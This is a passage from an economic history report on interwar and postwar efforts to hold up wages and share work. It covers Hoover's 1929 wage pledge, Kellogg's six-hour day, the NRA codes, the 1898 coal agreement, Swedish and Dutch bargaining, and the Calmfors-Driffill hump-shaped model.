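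Some employers did defend the policy as a way to protect demand. Among the eleven replies that TIME printed in late 1930, George Johnson of the Endicott Johnson shoe company wrote that reducing labour's income was "a direct and contributing cause" of depression. An executive of American Rolling Mill expected wage cuts to slow business down. Most of the others said only that they had no plans to cut, and the president of Colorado Fuel & Iron refused to promise anything. They were all answering a trade journalist who meant to publish their replies, so the replies are better evidence of which reasons sounded respectable than of which ones mattered.

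Ohanian thinks the real reason firms kept wages up was fear of unions. Union workers' pay had risen far above other workers' in the 1920s, and the courts had begun to uphold laws that protected organising. In his account, Hoover offered to keep the unions quiet if firms kept wages up and shared out the work. Ohanian calculates that a firm in his model would accept these terms if it otherwise faced at least a 10 percent chance each year that its workers would form a union. Labour largely kept the truce, and fewer working days were lost to strikes in 1930 than in any earlier year on record.

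Ohanian also has evidence from the Special Conference Committee, where executives of about a dozen of the largest companies met secretly to agree on labour policy. In March 1931 General Motors and Bethlehem Steel told the committee that they opposed wage cuts, while Goodyear was considering one. The main subject of that meeting was how to deal with union organisers after a cut. He adds that U.S. Steel and General Motors cut wages soon after Hoover refused to support a plan for legal cartels, which industry wanted.

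The evidence that firms feared unions is stronger than the evidence that Hoover offered them protection from unions in exchange for holding wages. Ohanian himself calls the protection implicit. Hoover was also an unlikely person to offer it, since in 1931 and 1932 he signed laws that helped unions. Rose observes that firms could have paid well to keep unions out without Hoover's help. Kaufman points out that U.S. Steel slashed wages in 1921 and 1922, when steel unions were stronger than in 1930. If unions explained the change in policy, he argues, the company should have held wages in the early 1920s and cut them in 1930. Ohanian's answer would be that the law had changed by 1930, so a weak union could expect to grow.

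Employers may also have avoided wage cuts to protect morale, the reason managers gave Bewley in the 1990s for not cutting pay. Dighe considers morale the most promising explanation of sticky wages in the 1930s among those based on workers' effort. But it does not explain why the same employers cut wages so readily in 1921.

Publicity could help explain which firms held out, though other motives may also have mattered. O'Brien recognised that each firm had a reason to free-ride on the others, and suggested that public disapproval and the secret committee restrained them. Rose replies that a secret agreement leaves the same temptation to cheat, and that the public pressure probably came from Hoover's conferences. Unlike the textile mills, companies named on the front page beside the promise had a reputation to lose, which gave them a private reason to delay wage cuts whether or not their executives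 cared about other companies' customers.

### Did the pledge deepen the Depression?

Ohanian blames the pledge for much of the early Depression. By late 1931, steady money wages and falling prices had raised the real hourly wage in manufacturing by more than 10 percent, which made workers more expensive to employ. In farming, which Hoover's request did not cover, real wages fell by about 25 percent between 1929 and 1931, and farmers worked slightly more hours than before.

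Ohanian estimated the effect using a model with two sectors. One represents manufacturing, mining, construction, transport and utilities, and has the real wages and short workweeks that manufacturers recorded. Wages in the other sector are free to fall. In the model, output and total hours worked are both almost 20 percent lower by the end of 1931 than they would otherwise have been.

The size of this result depends on Ohanian's assumption that firms believe from the start that the high wages and short weeks will last for ever. In his model, investment therefore rises briefly and then falls, and is 55 percent lower by the end of 1931. Earlier models that used the same wages but treated them as temporary, and left out the short week, produced a fall in output of only about 4 percent. Employers in 1929 made an open-ended promise during what they hoped would be a brief setback, and most broke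 it within two and a half years, so it is hard to see why they would have planned for permanently higher wages. Ohanian also attributes all of the recorded wage path and the shorter week to Hoover's programme, which Rose's comparisons leave in doubt.

There is better support for the general claim that wages reduce output when they fall more slowly than prices. *Nominal Wage Stickiness and Aggregate Supply in the Great Depression* (1996), by Ben Bernanke and Kevin Carey, found this in data for 22 countries. But Hoover had met only with American employers, so if wages were slow to fall in the other countries too, American wages might have been slow to fall without him. According to Taylor and Xue, Ranjit Dighe and Elizabeth Schmitt tested this for the United States in 2010 and found that wages had been sticky throughout the period between the wars and that the conferences made no measurable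 difference.

Taylor and Xue side with the critics of high wages. Using monthly data on American industries from 1920 to 1938, they found that when an industry's wages rose relative to its prices and productivity, its employment fell. This shows that expensive labour reduces employment in an industry, but it does not settle the argument over a general wage cut, because workers spend most of their wages on the products of other industries. Any sales that those wages support therefore appear in other industries' data. Keynes had made the same objection to economists who reasoned from one industry to the whole economy.

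J. Bradford De Long, whose review Taylor and Xue discuss, argues that the critics have cause and effect reversed. He thinks real wages were high because unemployment was high, and that cutting them would have deepened the Depression. Kaufman gives one reason, drawn from Keynes, which is that workers can agree to take fewer dollars but cannot control prices. If every firm pays less and prices fall with wages, labour is no cheaper in real terms and firms have no more reason to hire.

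Falling prices also do damage by raising real interest rates. Between the crash and August 1931, prices fell by roughly 8 percent a year. At that pace, a firm that borrows at 3 percent pays a real interest rate of about 12 percent, because it repays the loan in dollars that buy more than the ones it borrowed. Once interest rates reach zero, the central bank can no longer cut them to offset this, which economists call a liquidity trap. Wage cuts that make prices fall faster then raise real interest rates further.

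Jordan Roulleau-Pasdeloup and Anastasia Zhutova applied this reasoning to Hoover's policy in a 2015 model that Taylor and Xue describe. They estimated that without his push for high wages, the United States would have fallen into a liquidity trap two years earlier and had a worse Depression. In their model, employers who held their wage rates did protect demand, mainly by slowing the fall in prices and only partly through their own workers' spending. But their estimate, like Ohanian's, assumes that Hoover's request kept wages higher than they would otherwise have been. If Dighe and Schmitt are right that it did not, the pledge neither caused nor softened the slump.

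## Did work sharing and industry codes restrain wage cutting in the 1930s?

Most of the big manufacturers that kept up hourly wages for President Hoover until the autumn of 1931 cut their workers' hours in the meantime, and many of them called this work sharing. A firm that needs less labour can dismiss some workers or shorten everyone's week. Hoover saw the shorter week as a form of "indirect relief" for people who would otherwise need charity or public money (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback 2013, *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*). Over the next few years, employers and officials tried several ways of spreading work and holding up pay, starting with one company's scheme and ending with federal law.

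### Kellogg's six-hour day

The Kellogg cereal company of Battle Creek, Michigan, replaced its three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts on 1 December 1930. It guaranteed men at least $4 a day and raised women's hourly rates by 12.5 percent, then raised the women's rates again a year later, to 25 percent above the old level. The fullest record is Ethel Best's *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (1933), for which she interviewed 434 women at the plant for the federal Women's Bureau. The study does not name the company, but Hunnicutt's *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day* (1992) identifies it as Kellogg.

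The average number of women on the payroll rose 39 percent, from 298 to 415. Their normal week fell from 48 hours to 36, so their total hours rose only about 4 percent. Nearly all the new jobs came from dividing up existing work.

The hourly rate determines who pays for jobs created by sharing work. Suppose 300 workers on a 48-hour week earn 50 cents an hour, and the firm spreads the same work among 400 people on a 36-hour week.

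| Arrangement | Hourly rate | Weekly pay per worker | Firm's weekly payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 workers, 48 hours | 50 cents | $24.00 | $7,200 |
| 400 workers, 36 hours, old rate | 50 cents | $18.00 | $7,200 |
| 400 workers, rate up 12.5 percent | 56.25 cents | $20.25 | $8,100 |
| 400 workers, rate up 25 percent | 62.5 cents | $22.50 | $9,000 |
| 400 workers, weekly pay unchanged | 66.7 cents | $24.00 | $9,600 |

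At the old hourly rate, the original 300 workers pay for all the new jobs through smaller pay packets. With Kellogg's first raise, the firm pays 44 percent of the new workers' wages, and with the second it pays 80 percent. Unions wanted weekly pay to stay the same, which would have put the whole cost on employers.

Workers' actual pay fell more than the example suggests, partly because Kellogg stopped paying extra for evening and night work. Best compared 196 women's records from before the change with their records after both raises, and found that 77 percent were earning less, most often by 10 to 20 percent. Some women had begun to do washing they used to send out, so laundries lost some of their spending. Still, about three-quarters of those who had worked both schedules preferred the shorter one. Total pay probably rose, since Hunnicutt cites a 1931 *Business Week* report that Kellogg's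 workers as a whole were receiving more money.

Kellogg therefore went well beyond Hoover's request to keep hourly rates steady, though no law or order required it to. But its managers told Best that the plant had also benefited, producing more each day with lower overheads per unit and no longer needing meal breaks or a large cafeteria. Kellogg's scheme may have supported demand, but the managers described its aim as giving work to more people without adding much to the cost of running the plant.

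Kellogg's six-hour day outlasted the Depression. The company went back to eight hours during the Second World War, and in 1946 its workers voted by 1,477 to 440 to return to six. Management then let individual departments vote for longer shifts, and one after another they did. The last six-hour departments gave up the short day in December 1984, after the company threatened to move their jobs elsewhere. By then the workers were defending it for the free time it gave them. Hunnicutt found that Kellogg's managers had come to see creating jobs as a goal for the whole economy but not the responsibility of an individual firm.

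### Who paid for Share-the-Work

In August 1932 Hoover called another conference of industrial leaders and set up a committee to promote a shorter work week. Walter Teagle, president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, led its Share-the-Work campaign under the slogan "Job Security by Job Sharing". According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Five-Day Week* (1932), more than 3,000 organisations had joined by autumn, and Teagle hoped to find jobs for one to two million people.

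"It is impossible under present conditions to cut hours without cutting pay," Teagle said, adding that most workers were glad to make the sacrifice. His company had 38,000 employees instead of 30,000 because of its five-day week. If 38,000 people did the work of 30,000 at the same hourly rate, each earned about 21 percent less and the company's payroll did not change. Teagle compared the policy to rationing food in a famine, when nobody would feed two-thirds of the hungry and let the rest starve. In that comparison, the workers divide a fixed amount among themselves and the employer adds nothing.

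Fred Best (1981) reports in *The History and Current Relevance of Work Sharing* that workers came to dislike work sharing, though many thought it better than layoffs. He quotes a critic who said industry was "asking labor to bear the major costs of unemployment relief". The historian Philip Foner thought work sharing was simply a way to cut wages, a view Hunnicutt disputes. Even before Teagle's campaign, TIME had noted that supporters of the five-day week in 1929 had wanted to shorten the week without reducing pay, but that by 1931 firms were using it to save money.

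Work sharing kept people in jobs. Neumann and colleagues calculate that total hours worked in manufacturing halved between June 1930 and June 1932, while employment fell by 32 percent, from 7.56 million to 5.10 million. If the average week had stayed at 44.5 hours instead of falling to 32.8, the work available in 1932 would have employed only about 3.8 million people.

However, firms shorten the working week in most slumps. In the downturns of the 1920s, shorter weeks typically accounted for 36 percent of the fall in hours worked, and layoffs for the rest. Their share rose to 52 percent from November 1930 to August 1932, and to 71 percent over the next eleven months, when Teagle was campaigning. Neumann and colleagues credit Hoover's policies with some of the increase, though the depth of the Depression must also explain part of it.

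Dividing a given amount of work among more people does not increase total wages. It can raise spending a little if the people it keeps in work would otherwise have spent almost nothing, or if other workers stop worrying about losing their jobs and save less. The campaign's supporters did not rely on such effects. *The Share-the-Work Movement*, a supportive newspaper article, lists the campaign's three purposes, all of which concern the number of people in work. Sharing work also did not protect hourly wages, which were still far below their 1929 level in June 1933.

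### General Electric asks for a law

Some employers had already concluded that voluntary restraint would not be enough. On 16 September 1931, six days before U.S. Steel announced its wage cut, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that every industry form a trade association under federal supervision. Each association would match production to consumption and set common rules for its members. Companies would also provide pensions, life insurance and unemployment insurance, sharing the cost with their employees. Firms with 50 or more employees that traded across state lines would have three years to join before the law compelled them.

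Such benefits raise a firm's costs, so an employer who wanted to offer them and feared being undercut had good reason to ask for a law. But Swope also wanted firms to coordinate production, which could raise prices and profits even if the firms cared nothing about their workers' spending. Hoover rejected the plan as a scheme for monopoly. Ohanian linked his refusal to support legal cartels to the wage cuts that autumn.

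Other business leaders were more open about why they wanted compulsion. Dighe quotes Henry Harriman, president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complaining of "ruthless minorities" that lengthened hours and cut pay, and wanting them "roped, branded, and made to run with the herd". Edward Filene, who had called for a minimum wage in the 1920s, wrote in 1936 that employers who agreed on high wages could still be undersold by one who refused. He argued that higher wages had to be compulsory because decent employers were being "regimented by the meanest chiselers in our line".

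Harriman and Filene describe the same temptation to free-ride as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do in their model of AI layoffs. They also had something to gain from a minimum-wage law. Dighe notes that large corporations already tended to pay above-average wages, so a legal minimum would often cost them nothing and would restrain competitors that paid less.

### The Blue Eagle

In April 1933, a month after Franklin Roosevelt became president, the Senate passed a bill to limit the working week to 30 hours. Many in his administration thought this too extreme and drafted the National Industrial Recovery Act as an alternative. The Act became law in June and let each industry write a "code of fair competition" that became binding once Roosevelt approved it. Every code had to raise wages and shorten hours. In return, firms that followed their code were exempt from the antitrust laws, which normally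 stop competitors from acting together to fix prices or limit output.

Industries needed months to negotiate their codes, so Roosevelt asked employers to sign a temporary one, the President's Reemployment Agreement, which took effect on 1 August. It set a minimum wage of 35 to 40 cents an hour, more than the average for common labour. It limited the working week to 30 to 40 hours, with 35 as the general guide, and required that workers be free to bargain collectively. Its stated purpose, quoted by Dighe, was "to raise wages, create employment, and thus increase purchasing power". Demand was therefore an official reason for restraint, which it had not been under Share-the-Work.

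Firms that signed could display a badge called the Blue Eagle. According to Neumann and colleagues, the government sent 1.5 million volunteers to persuade households to promise to shop where they saw it. Hugh Johnson, who ran the National Recovery Administration, said losing the badge would be "a sentence of economic death". A consumer boycott could be a way out of the layoff trap, because it takes customers away from firms that do not hold back cost cutting.

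Employers rushed to join the agreement. Taylor (2007), in *Buy Now! Buy Here!*, reports that the White House received 10,000 telegrams of support from businessmen the day after Roosevelt's announcement. Even shopkeepers with no employees asked for the badge because they feared a boycott. Johnson claimed that by November 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up, either through the agreement or through an industry code. The agreement was voluntary, but the threat of a boycott made it nearly compulsory.

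The results were large and quick. Neumann and colleagues found that the average factory week fell from 42.9 hours in July 1933 to 33.8 in November. Average factory pay rose from 45 cents an hour in June 1933 to 58.8 cents a year later, almost its level at the time of the 1929 crash.

### Why firms stopped complying

The codes that replaced the agreement covered much more than wages and hours. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, count 765 industry and supplementary codes, of which more than 400 required firms to file their prices and give notice of any change. The fishing-tackle code banned sales below a "reasonable" cost, and the steel code banned new blast furnaces. Steelmakers had little reason to build any while so much capacity was idle, but such a ban could hold back investment, and with it firms' combined profits, once demand recovered.

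Taylor and Klein treat obeying a code as a calculation. A firm complies if

profit under the code − cost of complying

is at least as large as

profit from cheating − (chance of losing the Blue Eagle × business lost) − (chance of legal punishment × its cost).

Suppose a firm that follows the code earns 10 and spends 3 on higher wages and other requirements, leaving 7. If it cheats, it earns 12 but risks losing the badge, which would cost it 20, and a legal penalty of 10. If it expects a 30 percent chance of losing the badge and a 10 percent chance of the penalty, cheating is worth 12 − 6 − 1 = 5, which is less than 7, so it complies. If it later puts those chances at 10 percent and 2 percent, cheating is worth 12 − 2 − 0.2 = 9.8, which is more than 7, so it cheats.

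Few complaints about code violations reached court, although the penalties were severe. A violation could bring six months in prison and a fine of $500 a day, equal to the wages for 1,250 hours of work at 40 cents an hour. The government did not set up a division to enforce the codes until October 1933, the month it took away the first Blue Eagle, from a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana. Over the life of the Act, officials received 155,102 complaints, referred 7,136 of them to the national compliance office and took 564 to court, or about one in every 275 received.

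Compliance broke down in the spring of 1934. Taylor and Klein found that enforcement policy had changed little, but firms had learned that the government rarely punished violators. Hausman (2021), in *Planning on the Potomac*, dates the Act's greatest effect to the autumn of 1933 and the following winter.

Firms left the codes as the threat faded, which fits the layoff trap better than the coordination game. But they were also breaking rules on prices and output, and cheating on a price agreement is profitable even when wages are not in dispute. The breakdown therefore does not clearly show whether firms would have kept to an agreement on wages alone.

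On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the National Industrial Recovery Act unconstitutional. Dighe writes that firms made almost no cuts in money wages after the ruling, although millions of people were still out of work. He attributes this to morale and the fear of unions. Congress strengthened unions in July 1935 with a law protecting collective bargaining. A 1933 du Pont memo about the company's plants in Niagara Falls had already recommended a voluntary raise because it would be "very much cheaper than unionization". In a survey covering 1933 and 1934, companies that had raised wages cited avoiding labour unrest as a reason almost three times as often as negotiations with a union.

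### Did the codes slow the recovery?

Economists still disagree about whether higher wages and restricted competition helped the economy. The best-known case against them is *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) by Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian. In their model, the government lets firms in an industry act as a cartel if they pay high wages. Firms sell less at higher prices, and their existing workers bargain for a share of the extra profit. Because each worker costs more, firms hire fewer people, and the unemployed, who would accept lower pay, have no part in the bargaining.

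Output per adult was still 27 percent below its long-run trend in 1939, and Cole and Ohanian attribute about 60 percent of that shortfall, or roughly 16 percentage points, to these policies.

The policies would have had to last to have such a large effect, and firms were ignoring many of the codes within a year. Cole and Ohanian argue that the government continued to tolerate collusion after 1935 and that unions kept wages high, but Neumann and colleagues describe the 1935 labour law as weakly enforced until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937. The bargaining in the model also fits the codes poorly. Dighe found that industry dominated writing the codes, while the more than 90 percent of factory workers outside unions had no say.

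Gauti Eggertsson reached the opposite conclusion in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012). He agrees that cartels and higher wages normally reduce output, but he argues that they can increase it when interest rates are close to zero and people expect prices to fall, because they make people expect higher prices. At a zero interest rate, if the codes lead firms to expect prices to rise by 2 percent a year instead of falling by 8 percent, the real interest rate drops from almost 9 percent to about minus 2 percent. Firms then have a reason to invest now, and when everybody spends sooner, sales and employment rise.

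Eggertsson's result depends on prices that adjust slowly and interest rates that cannot go below zero, and Cole and Ohanian's model has neither. In his model, as in Roulleau-Pasdeloup and Zhutova's model of Hoover's wage policy, the gain comes mainly from lower real interest rates, not from workers' spending.

The timing of the American recovery does not settle the argument. Industrial production rebounded sharply between March and July 1933, before the Reemployment Agreement began, and total hours worked in manufacturing fell once it was in force. But firms might have bought and produced early because they expected the coming codes to raise prices, which would fit Eggertsson's theory.

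France offers a better test, because in 1936 its government left the gold standard, ordered large wage increases and limited working hours. Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression*, found that prices soon stopped falling and began to rise, as Eggertsson's mechanism requires, but output stagnated. They blame the stagnation particularly on the 40-hour law, and think the result is inconsistent with the kind of standard model Eggertsson used.

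In *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, Taylor (2011) estimates that the Reemployment Agreement's limit on hours created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months, but that the wage increases the agreement required cancelled close to half of that gain. The industry codes that followed eliminated most of the rest.

*Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) uses monthly records from individual factories to compare the jobs lost above the new limit on hours with the jobs gained just below it, and estimates that employment rose by about 24 percent in August 1933. The American Economic Association's summary, *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), treats this estimate as an upper bound because factories already working short weeks may have lost jobs. It also reports that the gains began to fade after October.

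The shorter week again lowered the weekly pay of people who already had jobs. Hourly earnings grew 9.4 percent faster in industries that had worked long weeks than in others, but weekly earnings in those industries still fell relative to the rest. A worker whose week dropped from 50 hours to 40 and whose hourly pay rose 9.4 percent would have taken home about 12 percent less.

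## What have industry wage agreements and employers' associations achieved?

The American industry codes of 1933 made competing firms pay the same minimum wage. Employers and unions have also agreed on common wages without such a law, often through an employers' association that bargains for its members. An association can negotiate pay for thousands of firms at once, so it should be well placed to protect the spending they all depend on.

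Few employers' associations have tried to protect demand through wage agreements. They have worried more about inflation and exports than about sales at home, and have usually wanted their agreements to hold wages down. American coal owners agreed to pay more in 1898, but they were trying to stop undercutting one another.

### How a common wage stops undercutting

If every firm in an industry has to pay the same wage, none can win customers by paying less. The OECD policy paper *Enhancing Sectoral Collective Bargaining in Chile* (2025) describes limiting wage competition as one function of collective bargaining. It adds that firms may have more reason to innovate when they can't raise profits by cutting pay.

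If wages are 60 percent of an industry's costs and all its firms agree to raise pay by 10 percent, each firm's costs rise by 6 percent. A firm that raised pay alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals, but if they all do it, they can all charge 6 percent more. A customer who used to spend $100 on their product and still buys the same amount now pays $106, which leaves $6 less to spend at other firms. The industry's workers have $6 more. Total spending barely changes, because the money has only moved from customers to workers.

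An industry wage agreement protects aggregate demand only if the raise comes out of money that would otherwise go unspent, such as profits that owners save. The firms that sign it have no particular reason to care whether it does, because they benefit by not being undercut by one another.

Industry agreements don't seem to raise average pay much either. The OECD compared similar workers and found that those under industry agreements earned no more on average than those without any agreement, although their pay was more equal. Workers with company-level agreements did earn more. The comparison could understate the effect, since firms outside an agreement may copy its wages to keep their staff.

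### The soft-coal agreement of 1898

In the 1890s, wages in American bituminous (soft) coal mines fell below subsistence and profits were inadequate too, according to a 1922 account by John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers, reprinted in Hellraisers Journal's *Miners to Celebrate Eight-Hour Day Victory*. Lewis blamed too many mines and unrestricted competition. The union had no more than 10,000 members when it called a strike in 1897, but about 150,000 men stopped work.

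The following year, mine owners from Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and western Pennsylvania, the four districts of the Central Competitive Field, signed a joint agreement with the union. The miners got higher wages and an eight-hour day. According to Lewis, the owners gained industrial peace and nearly uniform labour conditions, which were "of inestimable value to them". He did not mention what the miners would spend. Lewis was speaking for the union, but its president had reported in 1899 that many employers liked the agreement.

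The political scientist Peter Swenson has argued that employers can move part of the way towards a common wage on their own, by sharing information about pay and agreeing on what is fair, but that to go further they need a union, which can strike against a firm that pays less. Coal owners found cooperation difficult. Suffern, in a history of arbitration in the industry, records that first Illinois and then Indiana withdrew from an interstate conference set up in 1886.

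No law required anyone to sign the 1898 agreement. Mine owners in West Virginia, who competed with the four districts, had not responded to an invitation to the talks. Even so, the parties kept renewing the agreement for a year or two at a time, and by 1919 union agreements covered about 70 percent of the country's soft coal.

The last interstate agreement, a three-year deal signed at Jacksonville in 1924, set a basic rate of $7.50 for an eight-hour day. Non-union mines paid $4 to $5. Wages were about 60 percent of the cost of coal, so at equal output per miner, a mine paying $5 could produce coal 20 percent more cheaply than a union mine, and one paying $4 could produce it 28 percent more cheaply. TIME reported that West Virginia's non-union mines were cutting their prices and that the railways serving them were making large profits.

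| Soft-coal output, million tons | 1923 | 1929 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Indiana and Illinois (mostly union) | 146.1 | 102.7 | −30% |
| West Virginia (mostly non-union) | 107.9 | 138.5 | +28% |
| Kentucky (mostly non-union) | 44.8 | 60.5 | +35% |

Employers left the agreement one after another. Those in western Kentucky refused to be bound by the Jacksonville rate in 1924, and two large companies in West Virginia broke with the union in 1925. Many owners in western Pennsylvania and Ohio also stopped paying the rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the four-district agreement was the industry's basic agreement until the union's unsuccessful strikes of 1927 and 1928.

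This looks like the layoff trap, in which a firm always gains by breaking ranks. But prices would probably have fallen even without low wages in the south, because by 1923 the mines could produce 970 million tons a year and the country had never mined more than 579 million. The agreement may not have supported the miners' total income by then. Between 1923 and 1930, the number of miners fell by 46 percent in Illinois, 53 percent in Ohio and 61 percent in Indiana.

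### Binding the firms that stay out

Many governments have since dealt with the West Virginia problem by making wage agreements legally binding on every firm in the industry, including those that took no part in the talks. In France, these extensions bring almost all employees under an agreement. Austria gets a similar result by making every firm join the chamber of commerce that bargains for its industry. This report grades both arrangements as compelled.

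*The role of collective bargaining systems for labour market performance*, by Denk, Garnero and colleagues, argues that extending an agreement to firms that did not sign it holds competitors to the same terms and saves small firms the trouble of negotiating. Extensions also help pay for shared benefits such as training schemes, which would otherwise attract free riders. But established firms can use them to shut out newer or smaller competitors, which was the complaint in the *Pennington* coal case, though no extension was involved there. Denk and colleagues would allow an extension only when the employers who signed represent a large part of the industry, and would exempt firms in serious difficulty.

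Big firms could also misuse exemptions by agreeing to generous terms and then using an opt-out that their smaller rivals lack the staff or worker representatives to negotiate.

Extending a wage agreement to other firms stops them from paying less than the agreed wage but usually leaves them free to pay more. It therefore doesn't help employers who want to hold wages down, as Swedish employers did after the Second World War.

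### Sweden's employers and central bargaining

When almost everybody has a job, a firm that needs workers has to attract them from other firms. If it raises pay to do so, the others must match it or lose staff, so each employer's raise costs other employers money. When employers agree to restrain wages, the free rider is therefore the firm that secretly pays more.

The Swedish Employers' Confederation, SAF, was unusually good at imposing discipline. In 1906, with a broad lockout looming, the national union confederation LO accepted employers' right to hire and dismiss workers freely, and SAF accepted the unions. The government did not intervene, and Sweden had almost no union legislation until 1928. In the 1930s SAF used lockouts across several industries to push LO to take more control of its member unions.

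Swenson used this history to argue that employers as well as unions had wanted central bargaining. In his account, builders could pass higher wages on to customers at home, but exporters could not pass them on abroad. High pay in construction threatened exporters because they would have to match it to keep their workers. He saw the 1938 Saltsjöbaden Agreement between SAF and LO as an alliance of exporting firms and their unions to restrain the building workers.

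LO's representative council minutes from 1939 to 1959, which the delegates had agreed to keep secret, do not support that date. In 1938 half of LO's 32 unions had no national wage agreement, and except in years of wartime restraint, each union continued to get whatever wages it could. In 1941 the foundry workers compared a proposal for more coordination to Soviet wage policy.

Opinion changed after the war, when LO's economists began calculating how far wages could rise without upsetting the economy. In 1949 the finance minister estimated that total wages could rise by 300 to 500 million kronor, while LO's economist Rudolf Meidner estimated 600 to 700 million. Two years later, LO's chairman proposed that total pay should rise by 4 percent, with 9 or 10 percent for low-paid groups such as farm and forestry workers. LO decided to negotiate centrally, and by January 1952 the employers were demanding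 central talks too. After some years of going back and forth, SAF and LO set the terms of every wage round from 1956 to 1983.

As Swenson says, SAF wanted central bargaining when it arrived, but LO had its own reasons for it. Both were trying to prevent a spiral in which each group's raise pushed up prices for everyone else. LO could not ignore those prices because it represented most manual workers. Arne Geijer, its chairman in the 1960s, justified wage restraint by saying that society was more or less LO's members and their families.

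Employers with high productivity gained most. Suppose the best engineering firm could pay 120 and a struggling textile mill only 90. If both have to pay 105, the mill must improve or close, while the engineering firm keeps 15 that its workers might have won by bargaining alone. LO supported this levelling, which it called solidaristic wage policy, because it raised the lowest wages. The high profits it left in the best firms were also supposed to pay for investment.

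The agreements kept wages below what firms would have paid if they had bid freely for workers, but after the war Swedish wages still rose faster than productivity and workers' share of national income grew, which helped consumer spending. Unions pushed for those gains, though, and individual employers often paid more than the central agreement to get the workers they wanted. SAF could have tolerated rising wages in a boom even if it did not care about demand.

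The Social Democrats, who had close ties to LO, governed for most of this period, and the finance minister told LO's council what he thought the country could afford. The central system ended in 1983, when the engineering employers and the metalworkers' union made a separate agreement. Today manufacturing negotiates first, taking account of productivity and wages abroad, and its "cost mark" serves as a ceiling for raises in other industries. State mediators persuade those industries to respect it, partly by publicly shaming those that don't.

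### Wage restraint in the Netherlands and Germany

Statistics Netherlands' *Wassenaar Agreement marks turning point for labour market* reports that the Dutch economy shrank in both 1981 and 1982. On 24 November 1982, unions and employers' organisations agreed to restrain pay and share out work to reduce unemployment and make Dutch firms more competitive.

Zeggenschap's *Een historisch weekje* (2017) describes the Wassenaar agreement from inside the employers' federation VNO. Its chairman, Chris van Veen, reached the deal with Wim Kok of the FNV union federation, which had rejected an agreement on wage restraint two years earlier. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, says the economic crisis forced the two sides to agree. The government had also threatened to control wages by law if they did not, so it came close to compelling the agreement. Hassel (2003), in *The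 Politics of Social Pacts*, lists Wassenaar among successful cases of cooperation between governments, unions and employers.

The reasoning was nearly the opposite of the American employers' in 1929. The Dutch expected lower wages to raise profits, and higher profits to bring investment and jobs. According to the International Institute of Social History's *Polder Model*, real wages fell by a further 4 percent and the number of jobs grew by 8 percent. If the new jobs had paid as much as the old ones, the country's total real wages would have risen by about 4 percent. But many of the new jobs were low-paid, so the total must have risen less and may have fallen.

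Unemployment fell from 11 percent in 1983 to 2 percent in 2001. Wage restraint may have helped, but Onaran and Obst's study of the EU suggests it might not work if many countries do it at once.

German wages grew slowly in the 2000s, partly because industry agreements became easier to escape. These agreements had long contained opening clauses, which allowed a firm in trouble to pay less for a time. In 2003 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder warned that he would legislate if unions and employers did not leave more room for company deals. Since 2004, firms have used the clauses more generally to reduce labour costs.

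A firm that wants an exemption usually has to open its accounts to the union and promise to protect jobs or invest. Denk and colleagues cite a survey published in 2016 in which 14 percent of companies with a collective agreement departed from its rules on working time and 10 percent from its wages. Employers do make commitments in return for lower pay, but these deals protect jobs at the firm itself.

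Other German firms left the wage agreements. Employers' associations began to offer membership that did not bind firms to the agreement, and the government rarely extended agreements to firms outside them. As a result, agreements protected fewer workers, particularly in retail, where unions were weak. German wage restraint was therefore partly a collective policy to stay competitive and partly the kind of undercutting that had ended the American coal agreement.

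### The theory of Calmfors and Driffill

In the 1980s, many economists admired both Sweden's central bargaining and the United States' system, in which firms set pay separately. *Bargaining structure, corporatism and macroeconomic performance* (Calmfors and Driffill, 1988) offered an explanation for why both might work better than bargaining by industry, based on how strongly each system discourages wage increases that destroy jobs.

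Workers care about what their wages will buy, while employers care about wages relative to the price of their own product, because that determines whether hiring another person is profitable. Suppose a union wins a 10 percent raise in an industry that accounts for 5 percent of consumer spending, and firms that can pass on the cost raise their prices by 8 percent.

| Who gets the raise | Rise in the product's price | Rise in consumer prices | Gain in workers' buying power | Rise in labour cost relative to the product's price |
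|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| One industry | 8% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| The whole economy | 8% | 8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

When a single firm in a very competitive market raises pay, it can't raise its price, so it has to cut jobs or lose profit. Both sides know this when they bargain. If the whole industry raises pay together, all its firms can charge more because customers have few alternatives. Workers gain 9.6 percent, while their employers' real labour cost rises by only 1.9 percent. Neither side has much reason to limit the pay rise, because people outside the industry bear most of the cost.

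A national agreement covers everyone, so all prices rise together and workers lose most of their raise to higher prices. Each 1 percent they gain in purchasing power raises employers' real wage costs by 1 percent, as it does when a single firm bargains alone. Calmfors and Driffill concluded that wages would be highest, and employment lowest, with industry bargaining, so a graph of wages from firm-level to national bargaining would be hump-shaped.

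Calmfors (1993), in *Centralisation of Wage Bargaining and Macroeconomic Performance*, lists seven ways that one group's raise can harm others. It can raise the prices other people pay and the cost of materials for other firms. If it causes layoffs, taxpayers support more unemployed people, who compete with others for jobs. It can also discourage investment that would have benefited future workers, make other workers envious, and make it harder for other employers to recruit and motivate staff.

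Negotiators in a single firm do not take these harms into account, though competition limits them. Negotiators of an industry agreement consider only the harms that fall within the industry, such as the cost of firms poaching one another's workers. Negotiators of a national agreement consider nearly all of them, so Calmfors expected national bargaining to restrain wages more than firm-level bargaining does.

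The seven harms leave out the demand effect, which benefits other firms because one firm's raise brings them customers. A national employers' association that took this into account would sometimes have reason to accept higher wages, especially if interest rates could fall no further. In theory, an association big enough to take account of the inflation that raises cause is also big enough to take account of the demand lost when wages are held down, though it needn't do both.

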